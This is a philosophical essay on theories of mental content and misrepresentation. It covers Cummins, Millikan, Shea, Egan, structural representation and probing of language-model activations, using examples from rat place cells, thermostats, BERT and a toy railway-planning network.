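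The condition about processing rules out most accidental correspondences. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can define a relation among the calls that matches this order. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and do not compare them, so the calls do not represent relative height.

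### Place cells and planning a route

Shea's central example is the rat's place cells. The useful structure is the tendency of cells for nearby places to activate one another. The cells themselves are not laid out in the brain like places on a map.

When a rat is resting, its place cells often fire in sequences that follow routes it has taken before. They also fire in sequence before the rat sets off, and these sequences tend to lead to places where it has found or seen food. Shea's simplified account of how the rat uses them has three steps:

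1. As the rat explores, cells that fire one after another become connected.
2. Before it sets off, several sequences run from the cell for its present location to the cell for the place with food.
3. The rat takes the route whose sequence is shortest.

The real search probably runs through many routes in parallel. Either way, the rat uses co-activation of cells (*V*) as a stand-in for nearness of places (*H*). The correspondence between *V* and *H* explains how the rat reaches food efficiently from different starting points, so by Shea's definition the co-activation of two cells represents that two places are close together.

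Each cell gets its own content from its correlation with a place, but the relations between cells also contribute to content. Shea imagines a new cell that joins the network without ever responding to the rat's location. It would still represent a place, because of its connections to the other cells. A theory based only on correlation could not account for this cell's content.

The evidence that rats plan in this way is good but incomplete. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, who doubt that such mechanisms have content, question whether the rat's brain uses the forward sequences as substitutes for routes. In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) accept that more evidence is needed, but point out that the lack of it does not show that the cells fail to work as a map.

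By Shea's definition, the bee dance is not a structural representation, because watchers respond to one dance at a time and do not use the relation between two dances. Cummins's toy car does qualify once Shea gives it the task of finishing the maze and adds a mechanism that matches the pin's starting position on the card to the car's starting position in the maze. As the car moves, it uses distances along the card to keep its place. If it constantly detected its location instead, it would not be exploiting the correspondence between the card and the maze. Unlike Cummins, Shea thinks the card has no content until something uses it.

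Using a relation between two internal states is not enough for structural representation either. When we look at a nearby object, our eyes turn inwards. One state in the brain may represent the angle of the left eye and another the angle of the right, and the difference between them indicates how far away the object is. The brain can use this difference to guide a reach. But the difference represents the object's distance, not a relation between the two eye angles, so Shea does not count it as structural representation.

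Many slightly different correspondences will fit the same behaviour. Shea suggests a rough test for choosing between them: ask which one would most improve the system's chances of success if it held more exactly. He applies it to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, who trained people to reshape the silhouette of a bird until it matched a target picture. The birds varied in leg and neck length. Brain scans showed that the distances between patterns of activity matched the combined differences in leg and neck length.

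A closer match with leg length alone would have helped people somewhat, but a closer match with both features would have helped more. A closer match with the picture's overall size would have made almost no difference. The test therefore favours the two-feature content. Shea admits that the test will sometimes be inconclusive. It also depends on knowing what the task is.

### Four conditions for structural representation

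Later authors have tried to state more generally what makes an internal state work like a map. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposed four conditions, which Lee and Calder adopt:

- *Structural correspondence.* Relations within the vehicle match relations among the things the system is dealing with, as closely as the task requires.
- *Guidance of action.* The system exploits the match in deciding what to do.
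- *Use in absence.* The system can use the vehicle when the thing it represents is not present, as a rat does when it plans a route in advance. The usual term is "decouplability".
- *Detectable error.* The system can register that the vehicle fits badly, for instance because an action failed, and can revise it.

Lee and Calder think anything that meets all four conditions is a representation, but they allow that other things may represent in other ways. Shea's definition includes close counterparts of the first two conditions and omits the other two.

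Critics reply that some very simple devices meet the conditions. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, so the order of its states over time matches the order of the temperatures, and this match controls the heating. Facchin argues that engineers could modify such detectors to work offline and respond to errors. They would then meet all four conditions, though many philosophers would deny that they represent anything.

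Lee and Calder offer several answers. One is that maps and detectors differ in how rich their structure is. Another is that the modified detectors do represent. They concede that nobody has yet specified what kind of correspondence makes the difference. It may be best to treat structural representation as a matter of degree, since a rat's map supports many routes and the strip supports only one simple response.

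The fourth condition requires more than the possibility of error, since a bee dance can be false even if no bee ever finds out. But revision is useful evidence about what a vehicle is for. If a rat changes its map after getting lost in a particular maze, it was probably using the map for that maze.

### Error as a failure of fit

On this view, error is a mismatch between the correspondence that a task requires and the one that actually holds. Suppose two of a rat's place cells activate each other at an interval that its planning system treats as a distance of 10 centimetres. If the places those cells represent are really 50 centimetres apart, the rat may choose a longer route than necessary. The map still corresponds to many other arrangements of places, but those correspondences do not help the rat reach its food.

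Misrepresentation helps to explain failure, but the two are different. Shea notes that an animal can fail with an accurate representation because its movements go wrong, or succeed by luck with an inaccurate one. He also allows that selection can favour frequent false alarms, like those of Cummins's field mouse.

Cummins thought that theories like these confuse accuracy with usefulness. The disagreement is sharp in cases like one from Christopher Peacocke, which Shea discusses. An animal treats a predator 30 feet away as though it were 20 feet away, so it runs faster and survives more often. Peacocke takes this to be useful misrepresentation. But if the animal uses this representation only for running away, and its speed is the best one for a predator at 30 feet, then Millikan's and Shea's theories imply that it correctly represents the predator as 30 feet away.

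Shea accepts this result for simple systems. He thinks the state could represent 20 feet only if the animal had some other use for it, such as throwing stones that land 20 feet away. The same reasoning applies to Cummins's trout, whose jumping routine corrects for the bending of light in water. If the trout uses its visual state only for jumping, a use theorist should presumably say that the state correctly represents where the fly is, whereas Cummins says it represents the fly in the wrong place. The trout's behaviour could not show who is right, so the example supports Cummins only if we already think content is independent of use.

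### Whether targets are still needed

A separate notion of target adds little to an account of the bee dance. The dance is always about nectar, the hive and the sun's present position, and the watching bees' evolved responses fix both this subject and what the dance conveys about it. One can therefore call the dance true or false without identifying its target separately.

Lee and Calder keep the distinction between content and target for more flexible systems. They describe a rat that has learned one maze and is now running through another. The content of its map is the layout of the old maze, because the map developed there and still guides the rat by that layout. The target is the new maze, and the map is accurate to the extent that the two layouts overlap. Without a target, we could say that the map fits the old maze and not the new one, but not which of these facts determines whether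 it is accurate.

Shea's theory can describe this case without using the word "target". If the rat's place cells now respond to places in the new maze, their co-activation misrepresents how close those places are to each other. But this description still depends on which maze the cells stand in for, so the target is now part of the account of what each cell represents.

The use theory therefore keeps targets but makes them less independent of content than Cummins wanted. The history of the rat's planning system helps to fix the mapping rule, and the rat's current activity helps to fix the map's target. The map's content can still differ from its target, even though both depend partly on use. Cummins also relies on functions to fix targets, so the remaining dispute is whether functions select the mapping rule too.

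A separate notion of target is most useful when a system can apply one vehicle to different things. The rat makes a mistake if it follows its old map through the new maze, but presumably not if it is resting and the same sequence of cells replays yesterday's route through the old maze.

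## The view that content and target depend on the person explaining the system

Cummins and Millikan disagree about content, but both assume that facts about a system determine what its vehicles are for. Deflationists about representation doubt this. They accept that the vehicles are real and that computations operate on them, but they think we assign the content when we explain the system and choose it partly for our own convenience. The central claim, as Egan puts it in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, is that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between that state and what it is about.

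### A computation and its gloss

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) argues for this view by looking at what computational theories in psychology contain. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a filter takes in the brightness at each point of the retinal image, blurs the image slightly and computes a second derivative, which passes through zero wherever brightness changes sharply. Marr's official description of the filter is mathematical, though we could say informally that it finds edges. The same filter could do a different job in the auditory system.

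Another example is a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise, on which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object:

*x*(object) − *x*(hand) = the movement required

A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port could use the same subtraction to set a course, because the arithmetic is not specific to hands or ships. Egan calls a description in terms of the arithmetic alone *function-theoretic*. It specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, and it treats the mechanism's inputs and outputs as representing numbers or vectors.

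The theory still has to explain how people see or reach, so the theorist adds facts about the normal environment, for example that sharp changes in brightness often occur at object boundaries. According to Egan, the explanation is then, strictly speaking, complete. Saying that the filter's outputs represent edges is an *intentional gloss*, which helps readers see that the theory has answered their original question.

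A gloss can't be arbitrary, because the system has to use the vehicle in a way that helps with the capacity in question, and the vehicle usually has to track what the gloss mentions. But several glosses may meet these conditions. The frog's visual state could represent flies, food or small dark moving things, and Egan thinks it is "something of a fool's errand" to look for the one correct answer. Other philosophers treat this indeterminacy as a defect in a theory of content, though it follows from her view.

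She illustrates the choice with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states track the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism tracks shadows, which helps its owner see what is nearby. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. The new book is as accurate as the old one, but it sells badly on Earth because readers have to work out from an appendix how edgedows relate to edges.

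The best argument for Egan's position is that the gloss seems to add no predictions. The function, the way the mechanism computes it and the facts about the environment are enough to predict what the mechanism will do anywhere, including where it would be useless. She also argues, in *Content is pragmatic*, that Shea's theory makes content determinate only by relying on pragmatic considerations. This objection has some force because Shea's test for choosing between similar correspondences works only after someone has settled what the task is.

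Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that this position is stable. She thinks that, when pressed, it threatens to turn into dualism, a denial that mental content exists, or the ordinary project of explaining content by natural facts. One problem is that a theorist who chooses a gloss has a thought with content. If that content also depended on someone's gloss, the regress that Shea described for the word "cat" would arise again. In reply to a related worry, Egan says that computational psychology should not posit states that already have full-blooded meaning, because it hopes to explain meaning. This is reasonable, but it leaves the theorist's own thoughts unexplained.

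### What becomes of error

Egan keeps the notion of misrepresentation, but only relative to the capacity that the theorist wants to explain. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the state that we gloss as *edge*. The filter has still computed its usual function correctly. It has misrepresented the shadow only in the sense that computing that function in this light did not help the animal see what was there.

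Content and target therefore remain distinct on this view, though both are part of the explanation. The gloss gives the state its content, based on what the state tracks in normal conditions. The capacity being explained determines the target, which is whatever is in front of the animal now.

Changing the gloss can then remove an error. The response to the shadow is a mistake if the textbook for Earth uses the gloss *edge*, but correct if it uses *edgedow*, because a shadow is an edgedow. The animal still bumps into things, but the error is now in the further assumption that edgedows on Earth are edges. This is the same as the horse-or-cow problem, though Egan does not consider it a problem.

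A mechanism can also break down and give the wrong output for its mathematical function. This kind of error depends on which function we say the mechanism computes, as with Johnson's grade-averaging program, although it looks more objective. Egan accepts that even mathematical content has a "pragmatic rationale", since theorists choose from functions they already understand.

### Detectors that meet every condition

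Defenders of structural representation would reply that a map inside a rat is more than a convenient gloss, because the rat's brain uses it as a map. Facchin tries to undermine this reply in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. The job description challenge, posed by the philosopher William Ramsey, is to say what a state must do inside a system to count as a representation rather than just a link in a causal chain.

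Detectors are the usual examples of mere links. The position of a gun's firing pin depends on the position of the trigger. Designers include the pin for this reason, and the gun becomes unreliable if the two stop matching, but few people would say the pin represents the trigger. Facchin argues that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions for structural representation.

The metal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets hotter. This is a structural correspondence, because *longer than* among the strip's states matches *hotter than* among temperatures.

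**Guidance of action.** Gładziejewski and Miłkowski objected that this match makes no difference to how the thermostat works. It would run just as well if the strip were shortest at middling temperatures, as long as each length still triggered the right response. Facchin replies that order in time does matter. If the room goes from cool to mild to hot while the strip goes through its states for cool, hot and mild, the heating will respond wrongly. He argues that every detector must preserve order in time, because otherwise its states would carry no information.

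Researchers used artificial evolution to design a controller for a robot that had to follow a moving target. One touch sensor in the controller fed its noisy output back into itself. When the target was out of view, this activity made the robot spin until it found the target again.

**Detectable error.** A robot built by Simon Bovet predicts the input to each sense from activity in its other senses and motors, then compares the prediction with the actual input. The differences drive its motors. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. Facchin thinks its detectors meet all four conditions at once.

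He also describes an imaginary smoke alarm:

1. Smoke scatters light onto a sensor, which closes a switch and sounds the alarm.
2. Fires in this building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm is on the ceiling and never touches them.
3. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more charge and more fumes, so the charge tracks the fumes.
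4. The engineer also adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a second sensor detects heat. This corrects false alarms.

The charge rises and falls as the fumes do, and the alarm depends on this match. The capacitor has no contact with the fumes, and the system can correct it. The capacitor therefore meets all four conditions, but it works as a battery. Step 4 did not change how it works, so it is hard to see why that step should make it a representation.

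We could describe a false alarm in Cummins's terms. The charge has the content *fumes at this level*, its target is the air near the floor, and the two do not match. An engineer could repair the alarm without describing it this way. Facchin's argument therefore supports Egan's claim that such descriptions are optional, but only for structural content. He allows that states representing the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function may meet Ramsey's challenge, and he cites Egan's account of them.

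Lee and Calder mainly reply that maps have richer structure and that the modified detectors may really represent. They add that the second reply would not make everything a representation, because a single neuron that fires at a stimulus still fails their conditions. They also consider adding a fifth condition, but nobody has proposed a good one.

Facchin's argument seems weakest on guidance of action. A thermostat responds to each state of the strip separately and never compares two of them. The order of the states matches the order of the temperatures because each state matches its own temperature. By contrast, a rat that compares sequences of place cells uses a relation between cells. If an experimenter changed the connections between the cells but left each cell's response to its own place intact, the rat would presumably choose different routes. The same can't be done with the strip,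 because its states cannot change their order in time while each still matches the temperature. This difference looks real, although Facchin considers the distinction between detecting and sharing structure illusory. The difference shows that some systems exploit structure, but a deflationist can accept that and still ask why we should describe it in terms of content.

### Stipulating a task for a language model

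Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies a similar idea. She wants to test claims such as "the model got this wrong because it took a noun for a verb". Her method requires the investigator to stipulate a task, consisting of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

In Harding's imaginary example, researchers have trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Let *h* be the activations at some layer and *Z* a property, here a word's part of speech. Harding sets three criteria for saying that *h* represents *Z*.

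*Information.* The activations must carry information about *Z*, which she measures as

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error. With two equally common labels, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so if a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

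*Use.* The network must use this information for the task. The experimenter tests this by altering the activations so that probes predict *Z* with less confidence, while leaving other properties unchanged. The output should then get worse in the way expected from losing information about *Z*. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might go from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not show that the model had used information about singular and plural.

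Misrepresentation requires that the activations can be wrong about *Z*. To test for this, the experimenter pushes them towards the true label. If moving BERT's activations for "waltzes" from *verb* to *noun* makes it more likely to accept the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word.

In principle, these changes should affect every plausible way later layers might read *Z* and leave every other property unchanged. No experiment can check all of this. Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties most likely to interfere.

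Stipulation lets researchers measure each criterion and proceed without settling whether a language model's states refer to the world at all, a question Harding sets aside. It also suits current practice, since developers train a model in several stages with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks it was not trained on.

The drawback is that the results concern one task at a time. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this explains too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how he makes one journey. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion. He argues that a driver who stays on the highways does well with a map that is wrong about everything else, and that someone who orients an accurate map with a reversed compass will reliably get lost.

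Cummins's distinctions can handle both cases. The map is accurate about the driver's target, the highways, and the person with the compass is misusing an accurate map. But cases like these are a problem for Harding's test, which depends on whether correcting the representation improves the output. Cummins's trout, whose jumps already allow for the bending of light, would miss the fly if we corrected what it sees. The trout therefore doesn't misrepresent by Harding's test, though Cummins holds that it does.

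### Two researchers and one activation

Suppose that Ana and Ben are studying the same network as it processes the sentence about waltzes, and their probes classify the same activations as *verb*. Ana stipulates that the network's task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Ben studies how people misread sentences, so he stipulates that its task is to predict whether hurried readers will judge sentences grammatical. Suppose also that most of these readers take "waltzes" for a verb and reject the sentence.

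Both researchers push the activations from *verb* towards *noun*, and the network now accepts the sentence. The output is better by Ana's measure and worse by Ben's, so Ana concludes that the activations misrepresented the word, while Ben finds no error.

Ana and Ben agree about every measurement, and they can agree that the content is *verb*, but they differ about the target. Ana takes it to be the word's part of speech, while Ben takes it to be the part of speech that a hurried reader would give the word. They also have some choice about the content, since Ben could train his probe on readers' answers instead of a grammarian's. If those answers rarely differ, the two probes will be nearly identical.

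A deflationist would say that both researchers are right. The activations are in error for Ana's task but not for Ben's, just as an old metro map can mislead a traveller and still be useful to a historian. If Ana and Ben also agree about how the network would respond to every other input and intervention, it is hard to say what they could still disagree about.

The comparison with the map is weaker than it looks. The traveller and the historian each use the map, whereas Ana and Ben only study the activations, which the later layers use. If a bystander decides to treat the traveller's map as a guide to the old metro, the traveller still gets out at the wrong station. Stipulation alone also makes errors too easy to remove, because for any output someone can invent a task on which it scores perfectly. This need not bother a developer who wants the network to do Ana's task, but it leaves open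 whether the network itself mistook the word.

A deflationist could reply that some stipulations fit the network better than others. If the network gives the same answers as hurried readers on a hundred other sentences where those readers differ from the grammarians, an investigator can predict its behaviour from Ben's description but can only list its failures using Ana's. The network's training history might also favour one description. But a deflationist who appeals to such facts no longer leaves the choice of target to the investigator, and has moved towards the naturalism that Neander expected.

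## Whether structure has a definite content apart from its use

Cummins, Millikan and Egan can agree that a vehicle has its structure before anything reads it, but they disagree about whether it already has a content then. Cummins thinks the content comes with the structure. Millikan thinks the content depends on how some mechanism reads the vehicle, and Egan thinks it depends on how a theorist describes the vehicle.

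### Four stations and four activations

Suppose a railway line has four stations, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 km from one end. A network that plans journeys on this line has four units with activations of 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. To find out whether the activations correspond to the stations, we can pair each activation with a different station and check whether the pairing preserves certain relations. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible pairings, and the number that pass depends on what we require:

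| What the pairing must preserve | Pairings that pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Which items lie between which others | 2 |
| Ratios of distances | 1 |

Only two pairings preserve betweenness, the one in increasing order and its reverse, which pairs 0.0 with the station at 7 km. The reverse fails the test for ratios because each gap between neighbouring activations is twice the one before (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), but the gaps between stations, counted from the far end, halve each time (4, 2, 1 km).

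Once we have chosen the relations, ratios of distance determine which activation goes with which station, without any labels. But they do not determine what the activations are about, because four events at 0, 1, 3 and 7 hours after midnight fit equally well, and so do stations at 0, 2, 6 and 14 km.

If the third activation changes from 0.3 to 0.5, we would naturally say that the network puts the third station 2 km too far along the line. This assumes a target, because the new activations would exactly match a line with stations at 0, 1, 5 and 7 km. It also assumes a mapping rule, that one unit of activation stands for 10 km. If one unit stood for 6 km, the third station would be in the right place and the fourth would be 2.8 km short. If only betweenness mattered, there would be no error, since the activations are still in the right order.

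If distances between activations stand for distances between stations, no pairing or scale will make the new activations fit this line exactly. The structure alone is enough to show this, but not to show that the third activation is wrong or that the error is 2 km.

### Why correspondence is cheap

Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would tell us almost nothing, because any collection of things with the right number of members has that structure under some relation.

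For example, we can pair a spoon, a hat, a key and a candle with the original four activations, and define the "separation" of two objects as the distance between their activations. The separations then match the distances perfectly, because we defined them that way.

Shea gives a general recipe for such matches. Let *I* be a one-to-one pairing of vehicles with things, and let *f* be any operation that takes one vehicle to another. Then the operation

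*g*(*y*) = *I*(*f*(*I*⁻¹(*y*)))

takes one thing to another in a way that matches *f*. To apply it, we go from a thing *y* back to its vehicle, perform *f*, and then go forward to the thing paired with the result. The recipe works for any pairing, so it is trivial that some operation on the things matches *f*.

It is not trivial for a particular operation on one set of things to match a particular operation on another. Shea imagines a music class in which parents and children sit in a circle. Whether the child on Ann's left belongs to the parent on the left of Ann's parent depends on where people sit. If the two arrangements match throughout, we can use the children's seating to work out which adults sit next to each other.

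Newman's point therefore makes a structural theory empty only if the theory requires nothing more than that some relation or other should match. To avoid this, a structural theorist has to say which relations count and why.

Shea thinks Millikan's theory survives the objection because the bees' past success in finding nectar singles out one mapping rule from the many that exist, so Millikan does not have to start from an isomorphism and derive the content from it.

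### The mapping-rule challenge

Cummins can't answer in the same way, because he sets aside how a system reads its vehicles. Millikan asks what then makes one mapping rule the right one. Someone who claims that a paper map is isomorphic to Chicago has to choose which parts of the map to count, which relations among them to consider and, often, a few initial pairings between parts of the map and parts of the city. If any choice is allowed, we can treat the map as a single object with a single property, and it will match anything else that has a property. Similarly, a matrix in Cummins's chess machine could represent any position under a suitable mapping rule, so Millikan asks what determines whether it represents the current position correctly.

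Cummins accepts that a vehicle represents everything it is isomorphic to, and represents each equally. Millikan quotes him as saying that this "presents no problem, provided it does not make representational content indiscriminate".

Cummins replied to Millikan's review in *Reply to Millikan* (2000). His answer to the general worry about the abundance of isomorphisms also appears in his collected papers, *The World in the Head*. According to Yates's (2012) review of that book, Cummins thinks this abundance will trouble only people who confuse what a representation represents with its target.

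This is a good answer to the question of kilometres and hours. The four activations correspond both to the stations and to the events after midnight, but the network is planning a train journey, so its target is the railway. The activations' fit with the events is harmless, like an old metro map's chance fit with a metro in another country.

The answer doesn't help with the altered activation. We have already agreed that the target is this railway, but the error still depends on the mapping rule. One rule simply lists the stations, so that 0.0 stands for 0 km, 0.1 for 1 km, 0.5 for 3 km and 0.7 for 7 km. Under that rule, the altered activations represent the line perfectly. If a vehicle represents whatever it matches under any rule, these activations represent their target and the error disappears. Cummins wanted to avoid such indiscriminate content.

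He could try to exclude some of the rules by counting only natural relations, such as distance. That would exclude the arbitrary list, but not the rule with 6 km to the unit or the rule that preserves only order. He could also make the target more specific. Millikan notes that, strictly speaking, he takes a map to match some set of facts about Chicago, such as the layout of its streets or the heights of its districts, not the city as a whole. The target here could likewise be the distances between the four stations in kilometres. That would fix which relations count on the railway's side, but not how much activation stands for a kilometre.

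Cummins's own work suggests another restriction. In *More about Error*, an error is forced when no vehicle in the representational scheme represents the target. Millikan takes "scheme" to refer to a particular mapping from vehicles to things, one that the system is designed to use. This seems to be the only plausible meaning, because if every mapping rule were allowed, almost any scheme with enough parts would contain something that matched the target, and hardly any error would be forced. For example, a rule that converts Fahrenheit readings to the absolute scale would recover the ratios of temperature that Cummins says the Fahrenheit scale can't represent. A reading of 80 degrees would then correctly represent a temperature about 8 per cent higher than the one represented by a reading of 40.

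This is probably the most damaging objection to Cummins's account of content, because it shows that he needs a fixed mapping rule to draw a distinction he considers important. It does not show that use must supply the rule, but he has ruled out the most obvious alternatives, such as the causes that produce the vehicle, and has not proposed another.

### Whether use can say which uses are correct

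Cummins also argues against use theories. He accepts as trivially true that a state represents edges if and only if it is correct to apply it to edges, but he objects that nobody has managed to say which uses are correct without mentioning content.

One proposal, which Cummins associates with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, is that correct uses are the ones a rational system would make. Cummins replies that a rational system can't be required to form beliefs it can't represent, so we need to know what it can represent before we can say what would be rational for it. The proposal also fits badly with psychology. Representational explanations have worked best for early vision and language processing, where it makes little sense to ask whether a process is rational. Psychologists also hope to use representation to explain rationality, so they can't define representation in terms of rationality.

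Another proposal is that correct use is what the system would do if it never broke down or ran out of memory. But misrepresentation often results from sound processing of incomplete or misleading evidence. For example, a journey planner with last year's timetable can work flawlessly and still send people to the wrong platform.

Cummins argues that theories that appeal to survival get the order of explanation wrong. A rat's map helps the rat because it matches the maze, not the other way around. If "correct" just meant "useful to the rat's ancestors", we could not explain the map's usefulness by its correctness.

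The reply to this argument is that the match between the rat's brain cells and the maze exists whether or not it is useful, so a use theorist can still say that the rat found its food because of the match. Cummins anticipates this reply and answers that if the match fully explains the rat's success, then refusing to call it a representation until it has a history of selection makes being a representation irrelevant to the explanation.

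Cummins's objection seems right about history, since an exact copy of the rat would find the food equally well on its first morning. But the objection assumes that we already know which match is meant. The copy succeeds because its brain responds to particular relations among its cells, so we have to mention those relations to explain its success. The objection is therefore strong against making content depend on a long past, but much weaker against making it depend on how the system reads its vehicles now.

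He also compares conceptual role semantics to a simple theory of chemical valence. Chemists could assign a number to each element so that any combination adding up to zero forms a compound. The numbers would summarise which elements combine, but they could not explain why oxygen combines with two atoms of hydrogen. Similarly, if the content of a state merely summarises what the state leads to, it can't explain those effects.

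The comparison works less well against a theory built on mapping rules. Suppose the journey planner converts each unit of activation to 10 km, so an activation of 0.5 makes it stop a train 5 km along the line. This conversion explains where the train stops. To explain why nobody can get off there, we also need to know that the station is at 3 km, and no summary of the planner's internal workings contains that fact.

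### Content that a system has not learned to use

Cummins's other main argument starts from systems that learn to do more with vehicles they already have. *More about Error* gives an example from early neural network research. In 1987, Paul Smolensky worked out how to spread hierarchical structures, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, across the activations of many units. For some years, it was unclear how far networks could use the structure in these activations.

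In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and his co-authors argue that an adequate theory of content must allow for content that a system cannot yet use. They conclude that theories based on function are unacceptable as a foundation for cognitive science because those theories do not allow for such content.

In the railway example, suppose the network's later layers at first respond only to the order of the four activations, and the network answers questions such as which station comes after the second. Further training changes the later layers but not the activations, and the network can now output the distances between stations. Cummins would say that the activations represented the distances all along, which would explain why the network could learn to report them without acquiring new vehicles. He distinguishes this kind of learning from learning that gives a system a richer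 scheme and from learning that improves its reasoning.

Shea's theory can describe the same change without unexploited content. The gaps between the activations matched the distances before training, so the network had something it could learn to use. In Shea's terms, the correspondence was potentially exploitable, and it became exploitable when later processing became sensitive to it. A use theorist can also distinguish this kind of learning, which changes the reader, from the acquisition of a richer scheme, which changes the vehicles. Both theories predict that the network will learn easily because the match is already there, whether or not we call it content before training.

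Cummins and the use theorist disagree about when the error began. Suppose the third activation was 0.5 from the beginning. While the network used only the order of the activations, a use theorist should say that it represented the line correctly. Once training led the network to use distances, the use theorist should say that the same activations were wrong by 2 km, although neither they nor the railway had changed. Cummins would say that the error was there from the start but did no harm until the network began to use distances.

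Cummins's description sounds more natural, since we would say that a misplaced dot on a printed map was misplaced before anyone measured from it. But the mapmaker chose the printed map's scale. In the network, nothing gave the activations a scale until the later layers began to read distances from them, so the intuition about the map doesn't clearly carry over.

Cummins's view also gives the activations too much unexploited content. Before training, they corresponded to the events at 0, 1, 3 and 7 hours after midnight just as well as to the stations. If they already represented the distances, they also represented the hours, so that content doesn't explain why the network learned about distances in particular. One could explain this well by saying that the distances, unlike the hours, had shaped the activations in earlier training, but that explanation relies on where the activations came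 from. Cummins and his co-authors suspect that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content partly because they confuse representing something with indicating it, yet here indication seems to be what distinguishes the distances from the hours.

Shea's discussion of counting raises a similar problem. A young child can say "one", "two" and "three" before learning to count. Some relation among these sounds already matches the order of the numbers, because such relations are plentiful, but it means nothing to the child. When the child learns the sequence by heart, saying each word tends to bring the next one to mind, and the child can use this new relation. If every isomorphism counted as representation, the sounds would have represented the order of the numbers before the child learned any sequence. Few people would want to explain learning to count as discovering a content that the sounds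 already had.

Galileo's diagrams, Cummins's best-known example, are more convincing. The areas of his curved figures do seem to have represented distances, although the mathematicians of his day could not compare those areas. But Galileo had decided to read area as distance, and this rule, already in use for rectangles and triangles, covered the curved figures too. The example shows that a vehicle can have a content that nobody can work out, but not that it can have one without any way of reading vehicles of that kind.

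Yates raises a different doubt. He points out that, by Smolensky's own account, the grammatical structure we can recover from the network's activations doesn't cause the network to move from one state to the next. A structure that makes no difference to the network's behaviour can't explain that behaviour. Cummins could accept this, since he claims only that such content may matter later, once the system has learned to use it.

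### Whether a state could be wrong every time

Cummins argues that use theories cannot allow for a representation that is never correct, because its content would have to come from correct uses that do not exist. This would be a serious fault, because people can have a persistent illusion or a badly mistaken idea of something they have never seen clearly.

The argument assumes that each vehicle gets its content from its own successes, but the railway example shows that it need not. Suppose the third activation is 0.5 on every journey. The planner reads every activation at 10 km per unit, which successfully takes passengers to the other three stations. Those successes are enough to establish the rule, under which the third activation always places its station 2 km too far along. Similarly, a bee dance at an angle no bee has used before has a content, and it could be false every time it occurred.

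It is harder to see how every vehicle in a scheme could be wrong. If all the activations were 2 per cent too high, the station at 1 km would have an activation of 0.102. Shea allows for errors of this size. On his reading of Millikan, the theory gives an exact mapping rule that the system's past behaviour need only have followed approximately. The rule could be 10 km to the unit even if no journey had ever matched it exactly.

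But a rule of about 9.8 km to the unit would fit the activations exactly, and a critic could ask why that isn't the right rule. The answer depends on how the planner uses the activation. If it stops the train 1.02 km along the line and passengers walk back 20 metres, it is reading the activation at 10 km to the unit, and the activation is slightly wrong. If a later step always subtracts the extra 20 metres, a use theorist has no reason to call the activation wrong. Cummins would disagree, as he does about the trout whose jumps correct for the bending of light in water.

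A similar reply can be made to his example from Kant, in which people have only Euclidean images of a space that is not Euclidean. People also reason with these images. Someone who knows two angles of an imagined triangle will work out the third by assuming that all three add up to 180 degrees. This use of the image supports a Euclidean content even if no real triangle has angles that add up to exactly 180 degrees.

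Use theorists and Cummins disagree about a scheme that has always been badly wrong and has never helped its owner. If no design or history of success has given such a system a task, Shea's theory gives it no content, so it can't misrepresent anything, whereas Cummins would say that it misrepresents its target. It is unclear who is right, because the system's states could be described as a very inaccurate map of its surroundings or as no map at all. Even if they are a map, Cummins would need a mapping rule to say how they are wrong.

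### Structure without a reader

A system can use a relation among its vehicles only if that relation exists independently of how the system reacts to them. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has proposed instead that a system can create an isomorphism through an "interpretive code", as when people use written numerals to stand for masses. Shea objects that this would include a mechanism that looks up a response to each symbol in a list. The symbols would be related only through the responses they cause, so the mechanism would have no structure to exploit.

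Cummins is therefore right that vehicles have structure independently of their use, that this structure helps explain what a system can do and learn, and that some content goes beyond what the system has ever used successfully. But the stronger claim, that structure gives a vehicle a definite content without any way of reading it, fails unless something else supplies the mapping rule.

Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, suspects that Cummins distinguishes his own theory too sharply from use theories. He notes that a content can belong to a vehicle even if the vehicle has it only because of its relations to other things. The railway network seems to be such a case. The gaps between its activations would be the same if no later layer used them, but an activation of 0.5 represents a station as being at 5 km only because the later layers treat one unit as 10 km.

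Cummins might worry that this makes error impossible, since he thinks content and target must be fixed independently. But the planner can read activations in the same way while planning journeys on different lines. If it uses the same activations for the line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 km on Monday and for another line on Tuesday, how it reads them fixes what they represent on both days, and the journey it is planning fixes which line they have to match.

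## Whether content and target can be separated inside a trained network

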